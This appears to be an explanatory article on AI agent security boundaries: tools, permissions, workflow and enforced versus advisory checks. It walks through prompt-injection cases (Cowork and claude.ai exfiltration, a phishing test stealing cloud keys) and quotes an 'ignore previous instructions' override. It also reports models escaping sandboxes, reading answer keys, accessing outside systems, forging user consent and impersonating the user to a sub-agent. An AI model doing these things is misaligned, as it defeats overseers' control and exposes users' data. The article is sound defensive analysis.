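# The security boundary of an AI agent: model, tools, inherited permissions, workflow and verification

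## What is the security boundary of an AI agent?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. It might search a mailbox, change a customer record, run code or move money. An agent's security boundary is the limit of what it can bring about. Five things together determine that limit: the model, the tools it can reach, the permissions it inherits from people and accounts, the workflow around it, and the checks that must succeed before a sensitive action takes effect. A sensitive action is one whose effect is costly, regulated, hard to reverse or felt outside the organisation. This list of five is a synthesis, and no known standard defines it. The closest published works are Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), which divides an agent into four components, and OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026),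 a guide for the people who run corporate security.

One example is an AI agent that handles customer support for an online shop. It reads customers' tickets, looks up their accounts, drafts replies and can issue refunds. Anyone with an email address can open a ticket. The accounts hold home addresses and order histories, and refunds are hard to reverse.

### How an agent works

A program called the harness gives the model standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and the new ticket. This text is the model's context, and it contains all the information the model has about the case. The model responds with more text. If it needs the customer's order history, its output includes a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and fills in the arguments. The harness runs the lookup and adds the result to the context. The model then responds to the longer context,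 and the cycle repeats until an output contains no tool call. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* puts this cycle "at the heart of every AI agent".

Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model "never runs anything on its own." It emits a request and other code carries it out, so code outside the model can always refuse the request before any action is taken. A limit applied at that point is an enforced control if it holds regardless of what the model outputs. An instruction in the prompt, or a second model that reviews the first model's work, is an advisory check, which lowers the chance of a bad action but cannot rule one out.

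There may be no check at that moment. Anthropic's developer documentation calls one pass through the loop a turn. Answering a question about which files are in a folder might take two or three turns, while reworking a login module and its tests can take dozens of tool calls. The turns follow one another without returning control to the developer's program. Unless somebody has put a check into the loop, the support agent can go from reading a stranger's ticket to paying out a refund without a pause.

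In its guide, OpenAI describes a harness as the layer that connects a model to its instructions, context, tools and execution environment. OpenAI states that the harness does not itself isolate the model, and that isolation depends on the execution environment and the controls around it. The harness may run on an employee's laptop, a remote server, or partly on each. If it runs shell commands on an engineer's laptop under the engineer's login, those commands can read whatever the engineer can read, unless something else on the laptop prevents it.

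A tool is anything the agent can call, such as a function, a connector to a company system, a command shell or an outside service. Many tools now reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic created and later gave to the Linux Foundation. An application that contains a model (the host) uses connectors (clients) to talk to servers, which offer data and tools. Model Context Protocol (2026), the announcement of the current version, reports close to half a billion downloads a month for the main software kits. Each request is now self-contained and carries the protocol version and the client's identity. It also repeats the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can permit or refuse the call without reading the message body. A gateway could use the header to block the support agent's refund tool altogether, but to limit the size of a refund it would have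 to read the body, which contains the amount.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification tells implementers to treat tools as arbitrary code execution, to distrust a tool's description of its own behaviour unless it comes from a trusted server, and to get the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool. The specification also states that MCP cannot enforce these principles at the protocol level, so whoever builds the host has to enforce them.

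Prompt injection is text that reaches the model and steers it towards actions its operator did not authorise. Anthropic gives the example of an agent searching an inbox in which one email contains instructions to ignore all previous instructions and forward the last ten messages to an attacker. In the shop's case, a ticket might start with a complaint about a late parcel and further down include instructions to look up another customer and paste that customer's home address into the reply. The model receives both the complaint and the instructions as text in the same context.

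Agents depend on instructions that come from outside, so deleting them all would not solve this. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out that even a tool's documentation must steer the model for the model to use the tool. They imagine an agent asked to summarise an issue on GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent finds that the issue depends on another one and helpfully summarises both. They say this differs from an attack in where the new instruction came from and how far it shifts the task. They compare the problem to dynamic code loading, as when a web page pulls in scripts from elsewhere. Browsers handle that with rules about which scripts may load and what data each may read. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that agents have no equally dependable way to establish where an instruction came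 from, and no dependable sandbox for it once it is in the context.

### What computer security already knew

Much of the vocabulary for describing an agent's security boundary is fifty years old. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) defined a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and a permission as a particular form of access, such as reading or writing. Two of its design principles apply directly to agents.

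Least privilege means that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires, which limits the damage from an accident or error. The support agent needs to look up one customer at a time, not export the customer table. The principle is easy to apply in outline to ordinary software. A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. An agent's purpose depends on what the user asks it to do. Christodorescu and colleagues work through the request "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". The right policy would let the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, but do nothing else in GitLab or the user's browser session. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the right policy changes, and by now the context may contain text that a stranger wrote. Clearing the context before working out the new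 policy would be safe, but the agent would lose everything it had learned.

Complete mediation requires a system to check every access to every object for authority. Engineers in the early 1970s described the component that does this checking, the reference monitor, and set three conditions for trusting it. It must be tamper-proof, run on every access, and be small enough to analyse and test completely. Agent products have broken these conditions. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a flaw in Amp, Sourcegraph's coding agent, that let an injected prompt make the agent tamper with its own controls. The agent could edit its settings file and add commands to the list that ran without approval. In another of their cases, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asked for human approval before running many shell commands that could send data to unknown domains, but let the network utility "ping"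 run without it. An attacker could hide a stolen key in the address that ping looked up, and the lookup would send the key out.

The confused deputy is the older idea that fits agents most closely. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) recounts an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler was in a directory named SYSX, and the engineers gave it permission to write to files there so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

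Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler could not refuse all files in other directories, since users had good reasons to write there. A special check for the billing file would have missed every other sensitive file in SYSX. The code was correct when its author wrote it and became wrong when the engineers added the licence. Hardy argues that the compiler drew authority from both its user and its licence and had "no way to keep them apart". The remedy was a capability, a token that identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. A user who wants output in a certain file then has to supply the right to write there along with the name.

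The support agent is the same kind of deputy, because it takes requests from strangers and acts on them with the shop's access to every account. If anything, it is more vulnerable than the compiler, which accepted only a file name from its user, because the agent accepts whole paragraphs whose meaning affects what it does.

The last of the older ideas, zero trust, comes from corporate networks. Companies used to defend the edge of the network and give broad access to anyone who had logged in behind it. *Zero Trust Architecture*, published by the US standards institute NIST in August 2020, notes that modern enterprises, with their cloud services and remote staff, no longer have a single perimeter to defend, and that an attacker who gets past the network's edge can move around freely inside. Zero trust replaces the single check at the edge with a decision on each request for a resource. A policy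 decision point determines whether to allow the request, and a policy enforcement point opens or closes the connection.

NIST illustrates the aim of zero trust with an airport. Passengers pass one security checkpoint and then wait near the gates, all trusted to the same degree, and the checkpoint can impose no further rules on them. A checkpoint can apply more specific rules when the area behind it is smaller, so zero trust moves checkpoints closer to the resources. Suppose a support agent logs in to the customer database in the morning and makes four hundred lookups before evening, with the login as the only check. Zero trust would require approval for each lookup instead of relying mainly on the login.

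### The five parts

Each part of the definition contributes something that the other four cannot supply.

- The model turns context into proposed actions, so anyone who can write into the context has some influence over what it proposes.
- The tools determine which kinds of action are open to it at all.
- The inherited permissions, meaning access the agent holds because a user, a service account or a parent agent already held it, determine whose data and whose money those actions can touch.
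- The workflow consists of the triggers, inputs, memory, hand-offs and follow-on steps through which the work passes, and it determines who gets to put text in front of the model and what becomes of the output.
- The verification steps determine which proposals take effect only after something other than the model has agreed.

Changing any one of them can move the boundary, even if the rest stay the same. If the shop's agent looks up accounts through a service account that can read all of them, a hostile ticket can target any customer. If the same model and lookup tool use a credential that opens only the account of the person who wrote the ticket, the attack on other customers fails even when the model follows the ticket's instructions. A workflow change can also move the boundary. If the model and the original credential stay the same but drafts go out automatically instead of being read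 first by an employee, an address that the employee would have caught now reaches the attacker.

The parts should also be examined together because each can permit an action that nobody authorised. An agent's permissions are what the systems will let it do, while its authority is what the organisation has authorised it to do for the present task, which may be much less. In OpenAI's example, an agent that processes invoices detects that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to pay for a renewal so that its work can continue. The vendor may be on the approved list and the amount within the limit, but renewing means entering into a contract, which was not part of the task. An employee would recognise a new commitment and ask someone, and conventional software would stop because the case falls outside its rules. The agent may infer that the renewal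 helps and go ahead. OpenAI's remedy is to limit the agent's authority to the task and require independent approval before any new commitment.

### How the published versions compare

Anthropic lists the model, the harness, the tools and the environment as an agent's four components. The harness is the set of instructions and guardrails the model operates under. The environment includes both the product the agent runs in and the files, websites and systems it can reach from there, so the same agent's access and the stakes differ between a corporate laptop and a personal phone. Anthropic argues for looking beyond the model because a well-trained one can still be exploited through a badly configured harness, an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment.

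OpenAI lists the places where controls can go rather than the parts of the agent, so its headings correspond only roughly to those parts.

| Five-part list | Anthropic's components | OpenAI's places for controls |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Model | Model and orchestration |
| Tools | Tools | Agent and tool boundary |
| Inherited permissions | Part of the environment | Resource and destination boundary |
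| Workflow | Split between harness and environment | No separate place |
| Verification steps | Part of the harness | Agent and tool boundary; resource and destination boundary |
| No separate entry | Environment | Runtime and network boundary |
| No separate entry | No separate entry | Detection and response |

The five-part list omits the execution environment (the sixth row), which is the laptop, server or container where the agent's commands run. The environment belongs under reach, with the tools and permissions, because its files, its network connections and any passwords stored on it add to what the agent can get to. OpenAI calls that total the reachable surface. Someone who applied the list mechanically could miss the environment, because a shell counts as one tool even though what it can do depends almost entirely on the machine it runs on.

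In return, the list separates things that Anthropic's scheme groups together. In Anthropic's example, a harness might tell the model to flag any expense over $100, or never to submit expenses without the user's confirmation. Such a rule is advisory if it is written as an instruction to the model, but enforced if it is written into the code that submits the expenses. Both versions would count as harness, but only the enforced one still holds after a successful prompt injection. When verification is listed separately, anyone assessing a deployment has to establish which version it uses. OpenAI draws the same distinction and concludes that advisory checks should never be the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically.

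It also helps to list permissions separately. Anthropic advises customers to consider which permissions they grant, but its four components include access to systems under the environment, treating it as part of where the agent runs. That grouping is too coarse because permissions can change when the location doesn't, as with Hardy's compiler, which ran in the same place before and after the engineers gave it the licence.

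### What "boundary" means

Some of the confusion comes from the word "boundary". In *Boundaries, Not Trust Boundaries (Threat Model Thursday)*, Adam Shostack (2026) explains that the new edition of his threat modelling textbook drops the standard term "trust boundary" because some of his students could not get past the meaning of "trust". Even "boundary" alone, he notes, has three informal uses: a conceptual location, the policy that people expect to hold there, and the technical system that enforces it.

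All three apply to the shop's refunds. The location is the point where a call leaves the harness for the payment service. The policy might be that any refund above 50 dollars needs an employee's approval. The mechanism would be code in the payment service that rejects a larger refund without a recorded approval. A company can mark the location on a diagram, write the policy in a handbook and ask the model in its prompt to respect it, yet still lack the mechanism. When its staff say that refunds are "inside the boundary", they may mean only that the diagram shows them there.

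Shostack cites the Codecov incident, in which a script in a software build pipeline could read the pipeline's secrets and connect to arbitrary hosts. He thinks better boundaries could have prevented either, and that the outbound connections are easier to deal with, by forbidding them. The pipeline was well understood, but it lacked a rule about outbound traffic and a way to enforce it.

A sceptic might object that the model, its tools, other people's permissions, a business process and a set of approvals do not together form a boundary, because the list seems to cover everything and doesn't stop anything. A firewall or a locked door, by contrast, is a specific barrier that one can point to.

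The objection is right that the list stops nothing by itself. It sets out what an organisation has to assess. Enforcement happens at particular points within it, which can be as definite as any firewall. The refund limit, for example, is a few lines of code in one service. But nobody can judge from those lines alone whether the limit is sufficient. The agent may have another tool that grants store credit, which customers can spend like cash. It may be able to split one large refund into ten small ones, or a nightly job may pay out whatever the agent has marked as agreed. Finding such routes requires checking the tools, the permissions and the workflow, and may show that the limit belongs somewhere else.

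OpenAI's guide advises placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. In its example, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a private code repository. The repository contains text instructing the agent to install an unapproved software package and switch off a security test. According to the guide, instructions to the model are a weak defence here. The repository's rules should block both changes, and the agent should have permission to propose a fix but not to merge it. Limits on outbound traffic help contain anything else the agent tries. It may still waste time or propose something harmful, but the damage does not reach production.

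Part of the objection still holds. A system can enforce a rule only at a point where it can tell what an action means, and agents do not always have such a point. Christodorescu and colleagues call the resulting boundary "fuzzy". Conventional computers have layers, such as the hardware, the operating system and the network, and designers can write rules at the interfaces between them. An agent goes more or less directly from a sentence to a tool call. The problem is worst for agents that operate a web browser through clicks and keystrokes, because a rule about clicks cannot distinguish the button that sends a reply from the button that pays a refund. One research system, ceLLMate, instead enforces its rules on the web requests that leave the browser, since these identify the action regardless of which clicks produced it. It relies on website developers to supply information about what the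 requests do. Deriving the right rules automatically from a user's plain-language request is still a research problem. If the shop's agent issued refunds by clicking through the payment provider's website, the 50-dollar rule would have to apply to the outgoing web request, and the shop would need the provider's help to write it.

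## Why can the model not be the boundary by itself?

If the shop's model never obeyed an instruction in a customer's ticket, the shop would have much less need for a refund limit in the payment service or a credential that opens only one customer's account. Models have moved closer to this, and on one current test a single attack on the best of them succeeds about one time in a thousand. None has reached it, because of how language models take in text.

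### One stream of tokens

A model processes its whole context, including the shop's instructions and the customer's ticket, as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words converted to numbers. The harness marks where each part of the context starts and where it came from, but these marks are also tokens, and they work only to the extent that the model has learned to follow them.

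An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly compares this with an operating system, where hardware separates the core of the system (the kernel) from ordinary programs. The processor blocks any attempt by an ordinary program to write to the kernel's memory, whatever the program's purpose. Current language models have no such mechanism. Each new token depends on the whole context, including the ticket, because an agent could not answer a complaint that had no effect on its output.

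Developers train models to treat sources differently. OpenAI teaches its models to rank a developer's instructions above a user's. It also trains them against GPT-Red, an automated attacker, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). This training makes the model less likely to obey a planted instruction, but the model can still produce the tool call that the instruction requests. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* groups training with system prompts and classifiers, and says these measures shape "only what the agent tends to do" because models are probabilistic. If the shop removes the refund tool, however, the harness has nothing to run even if the model produces a refund call.

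### How often injected instructions succeed

Most of the published figures come from Gray Swan, a security firm that runs public competitions in attacking agents and builds benchmarks from the entries. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that on one Gray Swan benchmark, a single strong attack succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time, rising to 63% when the attacker had a hundred attempts. For the later Opus 4.7, Anthropic reports about 0.1% on single attempts and 5 to 6% after a hundred attempts by an attacker who adapts. The two results may come from different sets of attacks, but the improvement is too large for that to be the whole explanation.

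Anthropic has since retired the benchmark behind the Opus 4.7 figures because its models scored too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish them. The replacement covers coding, tool use and agents that operate a computer through its screen. Its current version contains 1,804 attacks that try to make an agent leak private data, destroy files, compromise a system or move money. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports an attack success rate of 0.1% for one attempt and 1.0% for fifteen. In the same comparison, the rate within fifteen attempts was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% for most others. On a nearly identical set of attacks, OpenAI reports a rate of 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

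The newer Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every injection test in its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced an upgrade to Fable in November.

A benchmark is a fixed collection of attacks, most of them written for use against other models. Opus 5's attack success rate over fifteen attempts was 2.0% in July and 4.8% in September, after Gray Swan added newer attacks. To better imitate a determined attacker, Anthropic also uses Shade, a Gray Swan tool that refines its attacks automatically. Shade gets 200 attempts at each of 40 coding tasks. The table shows how much Opus 5's results depend on the attacker and the setting. The July figures come from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, and the September figures come from its system card for Fable 5.1.

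| Test of Claude Opus 5 | Attempts that succeeded, no added safeguards | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier version of Shade (July) | 0.56% | 0.18% |
| Coding, earlier version of Shade (September) | 2.68% | 0.39% |
| Coding, stronger version of Shade (September) | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Operating a computer's screen (September) | 0.18% | 0.18% |
| Browsing the web (September) | 2.09% | 0% |

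The added safeguards are probes that inspect tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them. In the browser test, a classifier also reviews the agent's outgoing actions.

The first rise, from 0.56% to 2.68%, is probably related to a change in the test. In September a cybersecurity classifier could divert requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, as it does in Anthropic's products. The jump to 90.93% came from a better attacker, which Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic calls this test highly permissive because the attacker practises on the same tasks used for scoring. Real attackers usually don't know their target's details, and each new attempt increases the risk of detection. The result therefore doesn't mean that nine in ten attacks on a live agent would succeed. It does show that a success rate depends on both the model and the attacker,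 and can go out of date when either changes. The shop's payment service, by contrast, will reject a 60-dollar refund no matter how skilful the ticket's author is.

Against the stronger attacker, Fable 5.1 had a failure rate of 56.87%, but all the successful attacks came from responses written by Opus 4.8, which answered the diverted requests. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. That is a good result for Fable 5.1, although the classifier may have sent the most dangerous attacks to the older model. For a company running the agent, 56.87% is still the relevant figure, because an attacker faces whichever model answers.

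The browser results prompted the most optimism. In July, with added safeguards switched on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported the result but also cited OpenAI's admission the previous December that the problem may never be fully solved. Without the safeguards, 3.70% of attempts succeeded, so the model alone does not account for the July result. In the September version of the test, Anthropic's red-teamers developed the attacks against Opus 4.7 and then applied them to newer models. That is good evidence about known attacks, but weaker evidence about an attacker who studies the new system and adapts.

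### When the user delivers the attack

All of these tests hide the attack in material that the agent reads while it works for a user. In February 2026, during a controlled exercise against Anthropic's own staff, a researcher at the company put the attack in the user's own prompt instead. Writing like a colleague asking a small favour, the researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code, and the employee ran it. Most of the prompt looked like routine setup work, but one step told Claude to open the file that holds a user's access keys for Amazon's cloud, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 repeats.

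A defence based on the user's intent had nothing to detect in the phishing exercise, because the instruction to send the keys came from the user and the action matched the request exactly. The employee meant only to help a colleague, but nothing in the context showed that. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same thing. Such a defence can look for a mismatch when a shop's customer plants an instruction in a ticket, because the employee wanted a reply about a late parcel and the agent has begun to fetch somebody else's address.

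A model that treated every request to send keys elsewhere as suspect would catch this prompt, but it would also obstruct developers, who have ordinary reasons to move credentials between systems. The wording of a legitimate request can look much like that of an attempted theft. Anthropic concludes that only controls on the environment would have stopped the keys from being sent. One control would block the outgoing request and another would prevent the agent from accessing the file of keys, regardless of who wanted the action or why.

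After the exercise, staff shared the working prompt on the company's Slack to discuss it. Somebody pointed out that some of Anthropic's agents read Slack, which meant an agent might come across the attack. The company added a canary string, a distinctive piece of text used to detect whether any agent had picked up the prompt.

### Harm that nobody asked for

An agent can also do damage with no attacker involved. Anthropic reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task and have searched a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. In another case, a model identified the benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answer key. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes Claude models gaining unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations during tests.

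In one case from Anthropic's internal use of Fable 5.1, a check required the user's explicit consent before a deletion that would have freed computing power for the model's experiment. The model satisfied the check with a quotation of consent that the user had never written. In another case, a sub-agent refused to post a code review without direct orders from the user. Fable 5.1 started a second sub-agent with instructions that opened by claiming to be from the user, and a classifier blocked the command. According to Anthropic, such cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored, and in them the model was pursuing the user's task, not a goal of its own. The first case is still useful to anyone designing a check, because the check accepted evidence that the model could write itself.

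Newer models cause unintended harm less often on average. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces with email, messaging and sales software. Vague instructions and complicated permissions made mistakes easy, but every task could be done safely. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended harmful outcome in 18.8% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in 3.4%. For unauthorised transactions, the rate fell from 38.0% to 6.8%. When OpenAI also gave the models written rules on when to ask the user first, the overall rates fell to 8.0% for Sol and 3.0% for Astra.

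A lower error rate does not guarantee that the worst error will be less harmful. According to Anthropic, weaker models misread situations and make obvious errors, while stronger models make fewer mistakes but find more unexpected paths to a goal, often around "restrictions nobody thought to write down". In the shop, a weak model might misread an order number and refund the wrong customer. A stronger model would read the number correctly but might split the refund to get around the 50-dollar limit.

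GPT-6 Astra illustrates both tendencies. It made fewer errors in the workplace test, and it is the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. If Astra goes wrong on a poorly isolated machine, it has more ways to escape than its predecessor.

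Training can make a model less inclined to use those ways out. In another OpenAI test, each run began just after the software had refused the agent something, such as access to a file. Sol looked for a way around the refusal in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. A harder test offered a forbidden shortcut during nearly impossible hacking exercises. Sol made a substantial attack on the shortcut 55.4% of the time and Astra never did, though OpenAI cautions that this result does not establish that Astra would respect every limit in real use. Both tests measure what the models tend to do, but enforced controls have to allow for what a model could do when it departs from that tendency.

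### Does the model belong inside the boundary?

In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) writes that the model "must be excluded from its own trust boundary." Muruaga objects that most deployments rely on advisory checks, such as a prompt that tells the model to always ask before deleting. In Muruaga's design, software outside the model decides each request, and the model's output has no more power to grant permission than a web page the agent has read. O'Reilly extends a similar argument to models used as guards. An attacker can also fool a second model that decides whether an action looks dangerous, so the check should be ordinary code that compares the action with a fixed policy.

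The companies that build models give them a larger role. Anthropic counts the model as one of three places to put defences, along with the environment the agent runs in and the outside content it can reach. OpenAI goes further and describes alignment (training a model to act as its developers and users intend) as "the primary lever" against misaligned behaviour, with monitoring as an additional layer.

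Much of the dispute comes from using "boundary" in two senses. Muruaga's trust boundary contains the components that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold, such as the identity system, the policy engine and the approval service. A model that fails even one time in a thousand cannot be one of them. The five-part boundary is for assessment, so it has to include the model, because changing the model changes what is likely to go wrong and how often. Neither side denies the other's point. Anthropic accepts that protection in the model "can't stand alone", and Muruaga intends the design to work alongside defences against manipulation. Both would have the shop enforce its refund limit in the payment service.

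Anthropic and Muruaga still differ on how much access a better model should get. Anthropic says that a year earlier it would have rejected giving Claude enough access to take down an internal company service. Such access is now routine there, partly because safeguards and training have made failures less likely. Muruaga assumes that an attacker will eventually take over some component and sets limits according to the damage that component could then do, so a good benchmark score does not justify giving the model more access.

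Anthropic's approach is reasonable where people can undo the damage, as when engineers restart a service. For harm that is hard to reverse, the results for Opus 5 support Muruaga. A company that widened its coding agent's permissions in July because of the 0.56% attack success rate would have left them that wide for two months before learning that a better attacker could succeed in most attempts.

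### Where only the model can decide

Ordinary code cannot check every decision an agent makes. In one of O'Reilly's examples, a purchasing agent tries to approve an invoice for 1.2 million dollars, and a policy with a limit of 50,000 dollars rejects it. The policy can do this because the amount is a field in the request. Whether an email is a phishing attempt is a matter of judgement, and no field records it. For such cases, O'Reilly advises leaving the decision to the model and limiting the consequences by making actions reversible and having a person review those above some threshold. Muruaga's design does not cover these decisions either, because it restricts which actions an agent may take and in what combinations but does not determine whether a permitted action is the right one.

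The shop's agent makes such decisions all day. The payment service can reject a 60-dollar refund, but it cannot check whether a customer deserves a 40-dollar one. A filter on outgoing mail can check for another customer's address, but not for a misleading account of the returns policy. If a ticket contains a hidden instruction to approve a 40-dollar refund, the request passes every enforced check, and only the model's resistance protects the money. In this case, the fall from 27.0% to 8.5% between two OpenAI models would be worth paying for. A more resistant model also forces the attacker to send more tickets, which gives the shop's staff more chances to notice the attack.

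Model defences also matter when an agent works directly on someone's computer with little isolation. Anthropic says the model layer has to make up for missing controls on the environment. It built Claude Code's auto mode for that situation, using a classifier to approve or block actions. Anthropic reports that auto mode stops about 83% of overeager actions before they run.

An organisation that has to rely on the model in this way needs attack success rates measured on the kind of work its agent will do, with the safeguards and fallback models it will use. Rates from another setting can be badly misleading. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment without added safeguards. On a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

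## What can an agent reach through its tools?

The shop's support agent has four declared tools, which read tickets, look up accounts, send replies and issue refunds. An inventory can start with these tools, but listing only them can leave out most of what OpenAI counts as the reachable surface: the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach.

### Making the inventory

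For each declared tool, the inventory should record what the tool can read, what it can change and where it can send data. The tool's own description is weak evidence of these capabilities. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) tests a checker that scores MCP servers for risky capabilities, first by analysing their code and then by running it in a sandbox. One malicious server scored 0.0 on the code analysis and 60.7 in the sandbox. Tools that aren't malicious can also have more access than they need. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) describes a scanner that infers which files a tool needs, then runs the tool to see whether it returns the contents of other files.

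Suppose the shop adds a shell tool so that the agent can run a script over exported orders. This one tool lets the agent run every program on the machine. If an engineer has left the payment provider's command-line program installed and signed in, the agent can pay refunds through it, even if the shop removes the refund tool.

A browser with a person's saved logins has a similar effect, because it lets the agent act on every site where that person is signed in. OpenAI launched its Atlas browser with a "logged out mode" that withholds the user's credentials from the agent. Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", welcomes this mode in his *Prompt injection* series of posts but objects that the logged-in mode leaves security decisions to ordinary users.

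It is easy to overlook some of the network destinations an agent can reach. Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an attacker can send data out through any tool that can request a web page, load an image or offer the user a link to click. For example, an agent that checks parcel-tracking pages could put a customer's home address into the URL it requests, and the site's operator would receive it. It also matters who else can call the tools. *Exposed by Design* (2026) counts 687 tools on internet-facing MCP servers that offer shell execution without authentication.

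The remaining entries are files and credentials already in the execution environment, such as settings files and saved keys. The agent can reach these without anyone deliberately granting access. The cloud keys in Anthropic's phishing exercise are an example.

### Connecting a service does not approve everything in it

The shop connects its agent to a ticketing service to read tickets. The same connection may also let the agent delete tickets, export the customer list or create a new administrator. OpenAI warns organisations not to approve every action a service exposes just because the service is familiar, since searching tickets, changing records, sending data outside and administering the service carry different risks. It advises them to keep an inventory of approved capabilities, with each one's owner, expected effect and permitted deployments.

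An approval request that asks an employee to "allow the ticketing service" doesn't tell them what the agent is about to do. OpenAI wants reviewers to see the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, for example that the agent is about to send one customer's address to an outside mailbox. If the agent never needs an action, a company can leave that action out of the connection. Anthropic observes that a company can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more broadly than one that writes to live systems.

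### The Claude Cowork upload

Anthropic made a similar mistake with a network address. Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, runs code on the user's desktop in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The user picks a folder for the agent to work in. The virtual machine allowed outgoing traffic only to domains on an allowlist. The list included the domain of Anthropic's API, the interface through which programs use Claude, because Cowork needs the API to function.

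PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated an attack in January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview. The victim had connected a folder of confidential property documents to Cowork. They then uploaded a Word file disguised as a "skill", a file of instructions Claude can use for doing a task. The Word file contained a prompt injection hidden in white one-point text on a white background, with tight line spacing.

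When the victim asked Cowork to analyse the documents using the skill, the hidden text instructed Claude to send the largest available file to Anthropic's file-upload service and supplied the attacker's API key. Claude ran the command, and Cowork never asked for approval. The file, which contained financial figures and partial social security numbers, went into the attacker's Anthropic account, where the attacker could ask Claude questions about it.

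The demonstration used Claude Haiku, a smaller model. In a second test, PromptArmor hid the instructions in a guide for software developers and got the same kind of upload from Opus 4.5, which resists injections better.

In October 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger had warned Anthropic about the same route out of claude.ai, where Claude runs code on Anthropic's servers. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* says the default network setting, "Package managers only", also allowed traffic to Anthropic's API. Rehberger's injection made Claude save the user's last conversation to a file and upload it with the attacker's API key. Claude often refused when it saw a key in plain text, until Rehberger mixed in harmless code such as a line that prints "Hello, world". Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope, but reversed that decision five days later. Rehberger had suggested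 that the sandbox let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

Anthropic's eventual fix for Cowork follows the same idea. A proxy inside the virtual machine intercepts traffic to the API and passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that machine, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. The check has to run inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot tell Cowork requests apart from those of any other customer.

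Anthropic now describes an allowlist as a "capability grant". Allowing a domain allows every function available through it, which in this case included uploads to any Anthropic account. The token check prevents this on that domain only. Rehberger warned that other domains on the claude.ai list might permit similar attacks, and the same reasoning applies to any service that hosts many customers at one address. If the shop allows a cloud storage provider's domain so that its agent can fetch product photos, the agent may also be able to upload customer records to a stranger's storage there.

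### Combinations that are dangerous together

Cowork could read private files, read a document from a stranger and send data out, none of which was unusual on its own. Willison calls this combination of private data, untrusted content and external communication the "lethal trifecta". An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, collect the data and send it to the attacker, and removing any one of the three prevents this theft.

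People can assemble the trifecta without noticing, because MCP encourages them to connect tools from different sources. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) lists "parasitic tool chains" among the known attacks on MCP. In these attacks, each tool is legitimate and the harm comes from using them together. A single connection can also be enough. Willison's example is GitHub's official MCP server, which could read public issues that anyone may write, read private code repositories, and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed the private material. OpenAI recommends testing tools in combination as well as alone, and singles out a shell with unrestricted network access, which can bypass controls on other tools.

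The trifecta covers only the theft of data. An injected instruction to delete a database needs no outward channel. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the third condition to include changing anything. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
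- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three must not work autonomously. It needs a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation".

Meta gives an example for each permitted pair. A travel assistant may read the web and hold a customer's private details [AB] if a person confirms every booking and the assistant cannot visit URLs it has constructed itself. A research assistant may browse freely and fill in forms [AC] if it uses a sandboxed browser with no saved sessions. A coding agent may change production systems [BC] if a filter admits only material from trusted authors. An agent can also switch pairs during a session. For example, it can browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

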